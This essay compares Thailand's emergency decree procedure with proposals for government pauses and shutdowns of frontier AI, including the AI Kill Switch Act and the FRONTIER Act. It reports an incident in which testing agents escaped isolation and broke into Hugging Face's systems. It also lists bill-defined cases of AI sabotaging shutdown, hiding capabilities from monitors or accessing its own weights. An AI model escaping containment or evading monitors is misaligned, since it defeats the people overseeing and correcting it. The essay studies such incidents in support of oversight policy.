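# Thailand's emergency decrees as a model for a temporary government pause on frontier AI training

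## Two Thai emergency powers and the question of an AI pause

An emergency decree, in Thai *phra ratcha kamnot*, is a law that Thailand's cabinet can bring into force at once in the King's name. Parliament votes on it afterwards. Thai governments have used these decrees for purposes as different as borrowing money and rewriting security law. The discussion below is about whether a similar power would suit ordering companies to temporarily stop building their most capable AI models.

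Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems that a small number of companies train with very large amounts of computing power. Training takes weeks or months, and a bill can take longer to pass, so a government that learned of a serious danger partway through training might want to act before its legislature could. The Thai decree allows a government to act first and ask for the legislature's approval later.

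A Thai emergency decree has no expiry date once parliament approves it. The three-month limit that people tend to associate with Thai emergencies belongs to a separate power, the declared state of emergency. A country that copied the decree to pause AI training temporarily would get a permanent law unless its drafters included an end date.

### Thailand's government in outline

Thailand is a constitutional monarchy with a parliamentary government. Under the opening sections of its current constitution, which dates from 2017, sovereign power belongs to the people, and the King exercises it through parliament, the cabinet and the courts (English text in Office of the Council of State, *Thailand 2017*, 2017). A minister must countersign almost every law and royal command on affairs of state. So where a Thai legal text reads "the King may issue", the cabinet makes the decision in practice.

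The cabinet consists of a prime minister and up to 35 other ministers. Parliament, formally the National Assembly, consists of a House of Representatives with 500 elected members and a Senate with 200 members, whom the Senate candidates choose from among themselves. Only the House picks the prime minister, by an open vote of more than half its members, and the same majority can remove a minister or the whole cabinet. Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul and 17 ministers face 72 hours of no-confidence debate between 7 and 10 December 2026, according to The Star's *Thai PM Anutin and 17 ministers face no-confidence debate from Dec 7* (2026). Anutin's coalition holds 292 of the 500 seats, and Thai prime ministers usually have a House majority. A cabinet that issues an emergency decree therefore normally has a majority in the House that votes on it.

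The Constitutional Court is separate from the ordinary courts. Its nine judges rule on whether laws conform to the constitution, and members of either chamber can refer an emergency decree to them before that chamber votes on it.

All of this may change, because 60% of voters in a February 2026 referendum approved starting work on a new constitution. The 2017 constitution remains in force until a new one replaces it.

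### A law made in a hurry, and a state of emergency

Section 172 of the constitution allows the cabinet to issue an emergency decree when it considers the need urgent and unavoidable. The decree must be intended to protect national or public safety or the country's economic security, or to avert a public calamity. It has the force of an Act of parliament, so it can create offences, repeal older statutes and authorise government spending.

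The cabinet can use this power without soldiers or curfews. In May 2026 it approved a plan to borrow 400 billion baht, about 12 billion US dollars, by emergency decree, half to relieve living costs that the conflict in the Middle East had pushed up and half to help the country move away from fossil fuels. A group of 133 House members petitioned against the decree, but the Constitutional Court upheld it in July, as Xinhua's *Thailand's top court upholds govt's 12-bln-USD emergency borrowing decree* (2026) reports. The judges were unanimous on the main borrowing clause and split 7–2 on the energy transition. It is a little surprising that an emergency measure covers an energy transition, which takes years. The case is relevant to anyone considering the Thai model because it shows how broadly "emergency" can be interpreted.

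The declared emergency, by contrast, comes from a 2005 law with the rank of an ordinary statute. The Office of the Council of State's *Emergency Decree on Public Administration in Emergency Situation, B.E. 2548 (2005)* (2005) is the government's own English version ("B.E." stands for Buddhist Era). Under section 5, the prime minister may declare a state of emergency over all or part of the country with the cabinet's approval. If there is no time to consult the cabinet, the prime minister may declare it alone, but the declaration ends unless the cabinet approves it within three days. A declaration can last up to three months, and the prime minister may extend it, again with the cabinet's approval, by up to three months at a time.

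The law does not limit the number of extensions. In a second translation, *Emergency Decree on Public Administration in State of Emergency* (2005), from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), the prime minister announces "several successive extensions". Thai governments have renewed some declarations many times. Section 5 gives parliament no role in this process.

A declaration activates powers already in the 2005 law rather than making new law. The prime minister can impose a curfew, ban gatherings, restrict publications, close roads and buildings, and clear people out of an area. Legal powers that normally belong to individual ministers can pass to the prime minister during the emergency. If the emergency involves terrorism, violence or a grave threat to security, the prime minister can also declare a "serious situation", which adds powers to arrest and detain people with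 a court's permission, to carry out searches and seizures, and to monitor communications. Disobeying an order can bring two years in prison. Section 16 also prevents people from challenging orders under the law in the administrative courts, which normally hear challenges to officials' decisions.

The names are confusing. The 2005 law has "Emergency Decree" in its title because Thaksin Shinawatra's government made it by emergency decree, on 16 July 2005. English-language reports that Thailand is "extending the emergency decree" for another three months refer to a declaration made under this law, which itself does not need extending.

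That law also shows how long an emergency decree can last. It repealed a 1952 Act on the same subject. According to the official statement of grounds, which ICNL also translates, the old Act had been in force too long to deal quickly with newer kinds of threat, and the need for a replacement was urgent and inevitable. The legislature approved the decree within weeks. The archive entry for the Government of Thailand's *Emergency Decree on Public Administration in Situations of Emergency* (2005) lists an announcement of the approval dated 30 August. A year later a military coup removed Thaksin and abolished the constitution under which he had issued the decree, but the law remained in force.

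Thaksin's cabinet used an urgent procedure to create a standing power for all later emergencies. A cabinet worried about AI could impose a pause directly by decree, or it could use a decree to set up an authority that may order pauses whenever it sees fit. If parliament approved the decree, that authority would be permanent.

In short, the declared emergency has a time limit, which the cabinet can renew, and the emergency decree has none. Parliament can reject a decree, the Constitutional Court can strike it down and a later Act can repeal it, but the calendar alone will not end it. (Martial law is a further power, with its own section of the constitution and its own statute.)

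Read literally, both powers could apply to a data centre. The 2005 law allows the prime minister to forbid the use of a building and, in a "serious situation", to forbid any act so far as security requires. But its drafters had insurgents and riots in mind, and the law would be an awkward fit for AI training unless someone could tie the training to a grave threat. An emergency decree avoids this problem because its drafters can write whatever definitions they need. However, section 26 of the constitution requires a law that restricts people's rights to apply generally and not to aim at a particular case or person. A decree that named one AI company would probably fail that test, while one that covered every project above a certain size would stand a better chance.

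Many countries have something like the Thai decree, including Italy, Brazil, India and Spain. Article 86 of the Spanish constitution lets the government legislate by decree-law in a case of extraordinary and urgent need, and the lower house, the Congress of Deputies, must debate and vote on the decree within thirty days. Congress can ratify it, repeal it or put it through as a bill under an urgent procedure. The article also bars decrees on some subjects, including the basic institutions of the state, the rights of citizens and electoral law. Thailand's Section 172 has no thirty-day deadline or list of barred subjects, and requires the cabinet only to submit its decree without delay. In both countries, a decree that wins its vote stays in force.

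### Pausing a training run and switching off a model

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. Many thousands of chips, usually in one data centre or a few, process a vast amount of text and other data. At each step, the model makes a prediction, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and a program adjusts the weights according to how well the model did.

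A training run's length is the number of operations it needs divided by the number the chips complete each second. Suppose a run needs 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the company has 50,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together the chips complete 2 × 10¹⁹ a second, so the run lasts 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. With twice as many chips, it would last about 29 days. These are round numbers for illustration, and real runs vary a good deal in size and speed, but they typically take weeks or months.

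Chips fail often enough that engineers regularly save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint. This makes a pause technically simple for a company that wants to comply. It stops the job, keeps the last checkpoint and resumes from it when allowed. The main losses are time and the cost of idle machines.

Here, a *pause order* is a government order to temporarily suspend the training of frontier models, and a *shutdown order* is a government order to switch off or restrict a model already in use. The differences between them matter legally. Most current proposals for emergency power over AI, including most bills before legislatures, concern shutdown orders.

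When a model is in use, an official can point to incidents, complaints and victims. An unfinished model has usually done nothing to anybody outside the company, so the case for pausing it has to rest on a forecast, perhaps drawn from tests on an early checkpoint or from the previous model's behaviour. People can reasonably disagree about forecasts, which makes it much harder to say that an emergency exists than when something has already gone wrong.

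A training pause also affects different people than switching off a widely used model does. Switching off the model disrupts everyone who relies on it, including businesses and hospitals that had no part in the problem. A training pause mostly affects the developer and its investors, at least at first, which makes it easier for a government to impose and perhaps easier to leave in place longer than anyone intended.

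The best argument for acting early is that once a company has published a model's weights, anyone may have downloaded them, and no order can recall every copy. During training, the weights normally sit on machines the developer owns or rents. But a pause order does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. A government facing one would need the other kind of order, or both.

The line between training and deployment is not entirely clear. Companies often use a finished model internally, for tasks such as writing code, well before they release it to the public. A pause order that mentioned only training would not cover such a model, because its main training run is over. Whoever drafted the order would have to decide whether to include internal use.

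### Where the comparison turns

A search found no published proposals that take the Thai emergency decree as a model for AI, so the comparison is new and has no existing defenders or critics. A Thai cabinet would have little to pause, because the companies that train frontier models are mostly American and Chinese. But another country might borrow the decree's order of events, in which a measure takes full legal effect on the first day and is tested later. Whether that would work for AI depends on four questions.

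In Thailand, the cabinet judges whether there is an emergency, and it can usually see a flood or a jump in energy prices for itself. But most of the evidence about an unfinished AI model is inside the company training it.

An approved emergency decree does not expire, and a declared state of emergency ends only when the cabinet stops renewing it. A temporary pause on AI training would need a guaranteed end, which neither power provides.

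The Constitutional Court has 60 days to rule once it receives a challenge to a decree, about as long as the 58-day training run in the example above. If a court found after two months that the government had no grounds for its pause, the developer would already have lost as much time as the whole run needed.

An emergency decree is binding law in Thailand as soon as it takes effect, but such an order may not be able to stop a training run. The chips can be in one country, the company that rents them in another and the engineers in a third, and the government that issues the order may have authority over only one of them.

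## How a Thai emergency decree is issued, approved and ended

Sections 172 to 174 of Thailand's 2017 constitution govern emergency decrees. Section 172 sets out how the cabinet makes a decree and how parliament votes on it. Section 173 deals with challenges in the Constitutional Court, and section 174 creates a separate type of decree for taxes and currency. The English wording comes from an unofficial translation by the Office of the Council of State, and only the Thai text is binding.

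### Making the decree

Section 172 permits emergency decrees to maintain national safety, public safety or economic security, or to avert a public calamity. Public safety would fit a pause on AI training most easily. A government would not have to wait for an accident, because "maintaining" safety and "averting" a calamity both cover harm that has not happened yet.

The cabinet must also consider that it faces "an emergency of necessity and urgency which is unavoidable". The legal condition is the ministers' opinion, not the emergency itself. Section 172 does not require them to publish evidence or consult anyone outside the cabinet before they form that opinion.

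A chapter of a Chulalongkorn University law thesis, *ข้อพิจารณาเกี่ยวกับการควบคุมความชอบด้วยรัฐธรรมนูญของกฎหมายโดยศาลรัฐธรรมนูญ* (roughly, "Considerations on the Constitutional Court's control of the constitutionality of laws"), gives two reasons for trusting a cabinet with the power to issue emergency decrees. A government may need a law very quickly, or may need to keep it secret until it takes effect, and in either case an ordinary parliamentary debate could do damage. The chapter adds that the power is only for cases of necessity.

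The decree then goes to the King for signature. It is hard to know how much of a check this is. Section 172 sets no deadline for him to sign a decree and gives nobody a way to override a refusal. The constitution has an override procedure, but it mentions only bills. If the King refuses a bill or keeps it for ninety days, the two chambers can reaffirm it together by a two-thirds vote, which is 467 of their 700 members. If he still has not signed thirty days after receiving it again, the prime minister publishes it as law anyway.

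Read literally, this means the King could block a decree outright, although a determined parliament could pass a bill without his consent. In practice he acts on the cabinet's advice, and the constitution gives him no test for deciding whether an emergency exists. He would probably raise any doubts about a decree in private. A country that borrowed the Thai procedure should not count its head of state's signature as a safeguard unless it also gave that person grounds for refusing.

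The last step is to publish the decree in the Government Gazette, the official journal. A decree sets its own starting date, normally the day of publication or the day after, and from then on it binds people as an Act would. It still ranks below the constitution, and section 29 of the constitution forbids punishing anyone for something that was not an offence when they did it. If a decree made it a crime to run a very large training job, prosecutors could charge a company for continuing after the starting date, but not for training it had done before then.

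### The vote in parliament

The cabinet must submit the decree "without delay" at the next sitting of parliament. If parliament is out of session and waiting for the next ordinary session would cause a delay, the cabinet has to call an extraordinary one. Each chamber must then take up the decree at its first opportunity. The House of Representatives votes first, and there are four possible results:

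- The House rejects the decree. It lapses, and the Senate does not vote.
- Both chambers approve it. It continues in force as an Act.
- The House approves it, the Senate rejects it, and more than half of all existing MPs vote for it a second time. It continues in force as an Act.
- The House approves it, the Senate rejects it, and half of existing MPs or fewer vote for it the second time. It lapses.

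If the Senate rejects a decree, the House can reaffirm it only with the votes of "more than half of existing members". In a full House of 500 that means 251 votes, however many MPs turn up. The first House vote needs only a simple majority of those voting. A decree that MPs first approved by 240 to 200, with 60 absent, would therefore lapse if the Senate rejected it and only the same 240 MPs supported it again. Vacant seats lower the threshold, so with 490 MPs in office it would be 246.

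Anutin Charnvirakul's coalition has 292 seats, so it could lose the votes of 41 of its own MPs and still override the Senate. When the Senate rejects an ordinary bill, the House normally has to wait 180 days before it can override the rejection, or ten days if the bill concerns taxes, spending or borrowing. The House can override the rejection of a decree without waiting, and the decree stays in force while the two chambers disagree.

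Parliament can either approve or disapprove an emergency decree. Section 172 does not provide for amendments, so MPs who like most of a decree must accept the rest or reject all of it.

Section 172 also sets no fixed date for the vote. It requires action "without delay" and at the "first opportunity", but it gives no number of days and no consequence for missing these duties. For ordinary bills, the Senate normally has sixty days to finish and is otherwise treated as having approved the bill. Section 172 has no equivalent rule for decrees, and on its wording a decree stays in force if one of the chambers never votes on it. This is probably the weakest point in the design. A pause order modelled on it would need a rule that the order ends on a stated day if the legislature has not voted.

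Parliament cannot vote on an emergency decree after the House has been dissolved or its term has ended. During that time, section 126 bars the Senate from sitting except for a few matters, such as a regency, the royal succession, a declaration of war and appointments to certain offices, and emergency decrees are not among them. Unfinished bills lapse when the House's term ends or it is dissolved, but the section containing that rule does not mention decrees. A decree already in force therefore seems to stay in force without a vote until voters elect a new House and it meets, which can take months.

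Meanwhile the old cabinet stays on as a caretaker. It cannot approve projects or create obligations for the next cabinet, and it needs the Election Commission's consent to spend money from the emergency reserve. A decree to borrow money would be hard to reconcile with those limits. But a decree ordering companies to stop training AI models would cost the state little, and the constitution does not expressly forbid a caretaker cabinet from issuing one.

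A prime minister who expects to lose a vote on a decree might try to have the House dissolved first. Opposition MPs can partly protect against this with a no-confidence motion. Once a fifth of the House has submitted one, section 151 rules out a dissolution until the members withdraw the motion or it fails. But MPs can normally use this kind of motion only once a year, so an opposition that had already used it would have no protection.

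### The challenge in the Constitutional Court

Before a chamber approves a decree, at least a fifth of its existing members (100 of the 500 MPs or 40 of the 200 senators) can petition for a ruling from the Constitutional Court. The petition against the 2026 borrowing decree had 133 MPs' signatures, 33 more than it needed. MPs and senators apparently cannot combine their numbers, because each group petitions the president of its own chamber. On that reading, a group of 99 MPs and 39 senators would fail to reach the court.

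Petitioners can claim only that the decree breaches the first paragraph of section 172, which lists the four purposes. They cannot contest its urgency, because that requirement is in the second paragraph. The president of the chamber has three days to pass the petition on, and the court has sixty days from receiving it to rule. Parliament must postpone its consideration of the decree until the court announces its decision, but section 173 does not suspend the decree itself.

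Opponents who petition against a decree under section 173 may get it struck down, but they also delay parliament's vote on it by up to 63 days. The delay does them no harm if the government has a safe majority, because they would have lost the vote anyway. But if the numbers are close, the petition could keep in force a decree that parliament was about to reject. A cabinet that expected to lose the vote might even ask 100 of its own MPs to sign a petition, which section 173 would not prevent.

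Seventy members of parliament, a tenth of the two chambers combined, can send an ordinary bill to the Constitutional Court before the King signs it. The prime minister must then hold the bill back until the court rules, whereas an emergency decree stays in force while the court considers a challenge.

A constitutional challenge to a decree is also difficult to win. At least two-thirds of the judges in office, not just of those voting, must find against the decree, which means six judges on a full court of nine. If five judges think the decree unconstitutional and four think it valid, the decree stands. Vacancies can make the rule stricter. With eight judges, six must still agree, so a 5–3 vote against the decree would also leave it standing. With seven judges, the number needed falls to five.

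There may be a reasonable case for requiring more than a bare majority of judges to strike down a decree, because an emergency decree can change a great deal within days and undoing it retroactively is disruptive. But the requirement also means that a ruling in the government's favour is weak evidence that the decree was justified. Anyone reading such a ruling should look at how the judges split.

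Section 174 covers decrees on taxes, duties or currency that need "urgent and confidential consideration". Their main purpose is secrecy, since if a government announced a currency change or a higher import duty in a bill, traders could act on the news for weeks before it became law. The rules on parliamentary approval and lapse are the same as for other decrees, except that if parliament is in session, the cabinet must submit the decree to the House within three days, counting from the day after publication. The court tests decrees under section 173 against the four purposes, which section 174 does not include, so a tax or currency decree appears to be exempt from that kind of petition. The three-day rule is a useful precedent for drafting a pause order because it sets a deadline in days, while section 172 requires only that the cabinet submit a decree "without delay".

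Emergency decrees are much older than the 2017 constitution, and the main change over time has been in who reviews them. Another Chulalongkorn thesis, Waranya Thatsanisiwong's *Judicial review on constitutionality of the emergency decree* (2006), finds that at first only parliament reviewed them, and that later constitutions added a Constitutional Tribunal. The tribunal was partly political, since under the *Constitution of the Kingdom of Thailand* (1991) the president of the National Assembly chaired it and the two chambers chose six of its ten members. Parliament sometimes used its own power in this period. The legal scholar McDorman mentions a government decree that the elected House revoked because of a perceived threat to judicial independence. The 1997 constitution introduced the Constitutional Court, the one-fifth petition and the rule that a decree that fails in court was never law.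 Waranya thought this too weak, because the court could examine only a decree's purposes before parliament approved it and only its contents afterwards, and proposed letting it examine both at either stage. Under the 2007 constitution petitioners could go a little further. Judge Charoon Intachan's separate opinion in a case about a loan decree, *ความเห็นในการวินิจฉัยคดีส่วนตน* (2009), records a petition that invoked the second paragraph of the decree power as well as the first. After the 2014 coup, the *Constitution of the Kingdom of Thailand (Interim) B.E. 2557 (2014)* combined security and tax decrees in one section, gave the vote to a single appointed assembly and did not include a court petition in that section. The 2017 constitution has two chambers and a petition again, but the petition can concern only the first paragraph.

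### Lapse, and void from the start

A decree lapses if parliament rejects it, but whatever people did under it while it was in force remains valid. If the decree had amended or repealed an older law, that law comes back into force on the day the rejection takes effect. The decree's rules still apply to the period when it was in force.

After a vote to reject the decree, the prime minister must have the rejection published in the Gazette, and the decree ends the following day. Section 172 sets no deadline for publication, which leaves the timing to the head of the government that has just lost the vote. The drafters may have seen no need for a deadline because a long delay would be a scandal, but one would still be easy to add.

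A decree that the Constitutional Court strikes down is void from the start, so it cannot have repealed any older laws. Those laws were in force all along, even while everyone believed the decree had repealed them, and the constitution needs no rule to revive them.

Suppose a decree bans training runs above a certain size, and a regulator fines a company 10 million baht for breaking the ban in the second week. If parliament rejects the decree in the sixth week, the fine stands because it was lawful when the regulator imposed it. If the court strikes the decree down instead, the fine never had a legal basis, and the company has good grounds for seeking a refund. Section 173 does not set out how the company would recover the money, or whether it could claim compensation for the weeks its chips stood idle. Other laws would govern those questions, and other courts would probably decide them.

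The difference can also hurt people who relied on a decree. A firm might do something that an older safety rule prohibited because a decree had relaxed that rule. If the decree later lapses, the firm is still safe for the period when it was in force, but if a court rules against the decree, the older rule is treated as having applied the whole time. A court seems unlikely to punish a firm for following what looked like valid law, but section 173 itself contains no protection for the firm.

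For a company under a pause order, it matters who ends the order. MPs can vote to stop the pause for the future, but their vote leaves the penalties in place. Only the court can remove the legal basis for what has already happened, and that takes six votes. After a decree lapses, sections 172 to 174 do not stop the cabinet from issuing a similar one the next week, although a House that had just rejected the first could respond by removing the cabinet.

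### Why an approved decree has no expiry date

Under section 172, a decree that parliament has approved "shall continue to have the force of an Act". The three sections set time limits for steps in the procedure, such as the court's sixty days, but not for how long the decree lasts. According to the Chulalongkorn chapter, which discusses the same formula in the 1997 constitution, a decree gains permanent legal effect when parliament approves it.

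An approved emergency decree has the same force as an Act, so a later Act or a later emergency decree can repeal it. Section 172 also does not prohibit the cabinet from setting an expiry in the decree itself, such as after six months for a pause on AI training.

MPs cannot add an end date themselves, because they can only approve or disapprove the decree. If most of the House wanted a six-month pause but the cabinet sent a decree with no time limit, MPs could threaten to reject it unless the cabinet issued a new version. That might work with a weak government. Otherwise, they would have to approve the unlimited decree and amend it later by an ordinary Act. Twenty MPs can introduce the bill, but after the House passes it, the Senate can spend sixty days considering it and then reject it. The House must then wait another 180 days before it can override the rejection. This would take 240 days,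 or about eight months, so the pause would still be in force after the six months the House wanted.

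## The case for an emergency executive power over frontier AI

Thailand lets its cabinet make law before parliament votes because some dangers require a faster response. Supporters of an emergency power over AI apply the same reasoning, arguing that an AI incident can unfold within days, faster than a legislature can pass a bill. They also argue that a government likely to intervene anyway should do so under a law prepared in advance.

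These supporters include US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation backs their bill. California's state government recommended a shutdown power of its own in November 2026. The legal scholar Oren Perez has proposed emergency authority as part of a wider reform. In Britain, a group of MPs and peers sought a shutdown power through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the government refused the amendment.

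### Speed and preparation

The argument about speed gets much of its strength from an incident in July 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with about 1,200 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages and got out onto the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

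No legislature could have passed a law in that time. An official with the power to order a shutdown would also have struggled, because for four days nobody knew which company should receive the order. The incident is good evidence that legislation is too slow, but weaker evidence that an executive order would be fast enough. An order might have been more useful afterwards, to keep the agents offline until OpenAI understood what had happened.

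The argument for preparation draws on events in June 2026, when the US government used export-control law to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, which led the company to withdraw them from everyone. LawAI, an AI law research organisation, criticised the government for scrambling to use powers designed for other purposes and for giving the company no due process, and called for legislation as soon as possible. Anthropic contested the order but, as Perez notes, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process.

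Lieu uses both episodes to argue for his bill, saying the federal government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In the same announcement, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that companies that can reliably stop their systems will find it easier to sell them for high-stakes work, much as good brakes allow a car to go faster. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns about the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI, also supports the bill but says it leaves more to do.

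Beall wants AI to accelerate and Leahy is worried about where it is heading, yet both want a working off switch and a government able to use it. Their agreement is fairly narrow, since neither calls for a pause on training in these statements.

Lieu's office says that 86% of voters in an AI Policy Institute poll supported requiring companies to have a guaranteed ability to shut down their AI systems. Some of those voters may not want a cabinet secretary to decide when companies must use it.

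### Perez's study of how often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, supports emergency authority but dislikes the phrase "kill switch". He thinks it makes stopping an AI system sound like an engineering problem, when the law also has to settle who may act and on what grounds. His theory has four dimensions:

- Technical affordances: what it is possible to interrupt.
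- Interruption authority: who may stop what.
- Epistemic triggers: what evidence justifies a stop.
- Epistemic standing: whose knowledge counts in the decision.

Perez compares AI with older machines. Anyone may press an escalator's red stop button, but people do not always do so. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. An industrial process plant must be shut down in the right sequence, and stopping a railway in one place affects the rest of the network. Perez considers AI agents harder still to stop. No single person or company controls everything an agent runs on, so halting one part may not halt the rest, and the agent may try to get around the stop.

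A training run is probably more like the process plant than the agents, because one developer usually controls it and engineers can save a checkpoint and stop the job. The harder questions for a pause order are about authority and evidence.

Perez also tested his theory on about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently, following a protocol he had fixed in advance. He kept 1,213 for the analysis and found no stop in roughly 80% of them, or about 970. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, he looked at whether legal authority or technical capacity was missing.

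The gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, but mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. This complicates the case for emergency powers, because the incidents that worry Lieu most involve agents. If nobody has the technical means to stop an agent, authorizing a minister to order a stop will not help much. Perez's result better supports a duty to build and maintain the means of stopping a system, which the minister could then use.

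The true share of dangerous systems that nobody stops could be well below 80%, because a collection of harmful incidents will tend to leave out systems that someone stopped before they did any harm. Using two models from different laboratories reduces the risk that one model's quirks drive the result, but both could still make the same mistakes, especially when judging whether a stop would have been possible. Because the incidents involve only systems that had already caused harm, we cannot tell from them how often a government would have had good reason to interrupt a training run, or how often it would have been wrong to.

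Perez then surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specified how to coordinate an interruption, what evidence to preserve and when operation could resume. Rules for restarting matter a great deal for a temporary pause, because without them a company may not know how to get permission to continue.

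Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each site where that is possible, emergency authority to order an interruption at the infrastructure layer, enforceable access to evidence for supervisors and independent evaluators, and safeguards for when a stop fails. His article is about systems already in operation, but authority over infrastructure could also be relevant to training, because a data centre can cut off computing power to a model in training as well as to one in use.

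### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order them to do so.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The 58-day training run described earlier uses 50,000 chips for about 1,390 hours each, or about 69 million chip-hours. It would exceed the threshold if renting a chip cost more than about $1.44 an hour. If computing became cheaper, a run of the same size could fall below the threshold.

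The company must also operate the technology, make it available to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with no customers would be exempt. Under a strict reading of "such technology", a new model might also be exempt in its first year because it would have had no revenue the year before. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could use those updates to close gaps like these.

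The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four types, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
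- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second of these requires harm. The bill's examples of loss of control include a system changing its own safety restrictions or accessing its own weights without permission. But its general definition is broad enough to cover some fairly ordinary malfunctions, and a company might reasonably object that almost any badly behaved agent is pursuing an unintended goal.

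The bill's exclusion for testing could also exempt the incident that Lieu's office says the bill responds to, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they escaped. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, but the bill would be clearer if it explicitly covered escapes from testing.

The Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It could tell a company to stop inference (running the model to produce answers), cut off some or all users, or shut the system down. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practical, and confirm that it had complied, and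 government inspectors would verify this.

A company that objected would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order would remain in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal, so the company would have a decision by the seventh day at the latest. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

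A company that disobeys an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At that rate, a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue in 25 days. Other violations of the bill, such as failing to maintain the shutdown capability, carry fines of up to $2 million a day.

The bill's most surprising omission is an end date for orders. An order would last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside, and the bill does not specify when the Secretary must withdraw it. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident, the company and the actions ordered, but the bill does not set a deadline for the report or provide for Congress to vote on the order.

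The bill is also a poor fit for a pause on training. It covers companies that offer AI to others, and most of the actions it lists concern access to a model and its operation. A company covered because of one released model might also have to answer for an incident involving another model it uses only internally. But an order would still require an incident, so the Secretary would have no grounds to act if a training run were going to plan and the only problem were what the model might be able to do in two months.

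The bill allows an emergency order only after an incident has happened. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the bill more broadly, as letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill refers to credible risk in its provisions on the gradual measures that companies may have to prepare, such as slowing a system down or restricting a capability.

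### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a longer bill on the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Most of the bill concerns safety reports and audits, but section 8 would create an emergency power that can stop training.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The power would apply to any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, even if the company has no customers. The 58-day example run, at exactly 10²⁶ operations, would fall just short. Because the bill lists internal use separately, the power would also cover the period after training when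 a company is using a model privately.

The Secretary must find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, engaging in serious criminal conduct or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

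"Imminent" here means that the risk is present or impending. On a literal reading, the harm could be some way off, as long as the risk exists now. This would help a Secretary who wanted to stop a training run because of what the finished model might do. A court might read the word more narrowly, and it is hard to predict which reading it would adopt.

The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk was too imminent. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The company would have ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.

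A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons, and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. If the Secretary used the full 45 days and then the full 90, a company could be suspended for 135 days before the first renewal, more than twice the length of the example training run.

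These deadlines put pressure on the government. If the Secretary has not finished the hearing by day 45, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary cannot issue another against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, however, a Secretary who ignores a petition wins by default. The FRONTIER Act's rule is better because a government that has stopped a company in an emergency should have a strong reason to finish examining the evidence.

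The order must also state the conditions for ending it. The Secretary must rescind the order if the company meets those conditions, or if lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. The company can apply for rescission at any time and should have an answer within 14 days. These provisions address much of Perez's complaint that stopping rules neglect the restart. A suspension can also be partial. For instance, the Secretary could forbid further training until the developer had installed specified security measures.

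No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. As the bill is worded, a provisional order that lapsed without a final order might never come before a judge, even if it had interrupted training for six weeks. A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to expedite the case but could overturn the order only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or unlawful.

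Congress would receive a copy of each order and the Secretary's reasons for it within three days, and a report on the use of the power at least twice a year. It would not vote on orders. Each violation could bring civil penalties of up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations could also bring up to ten years in prison.

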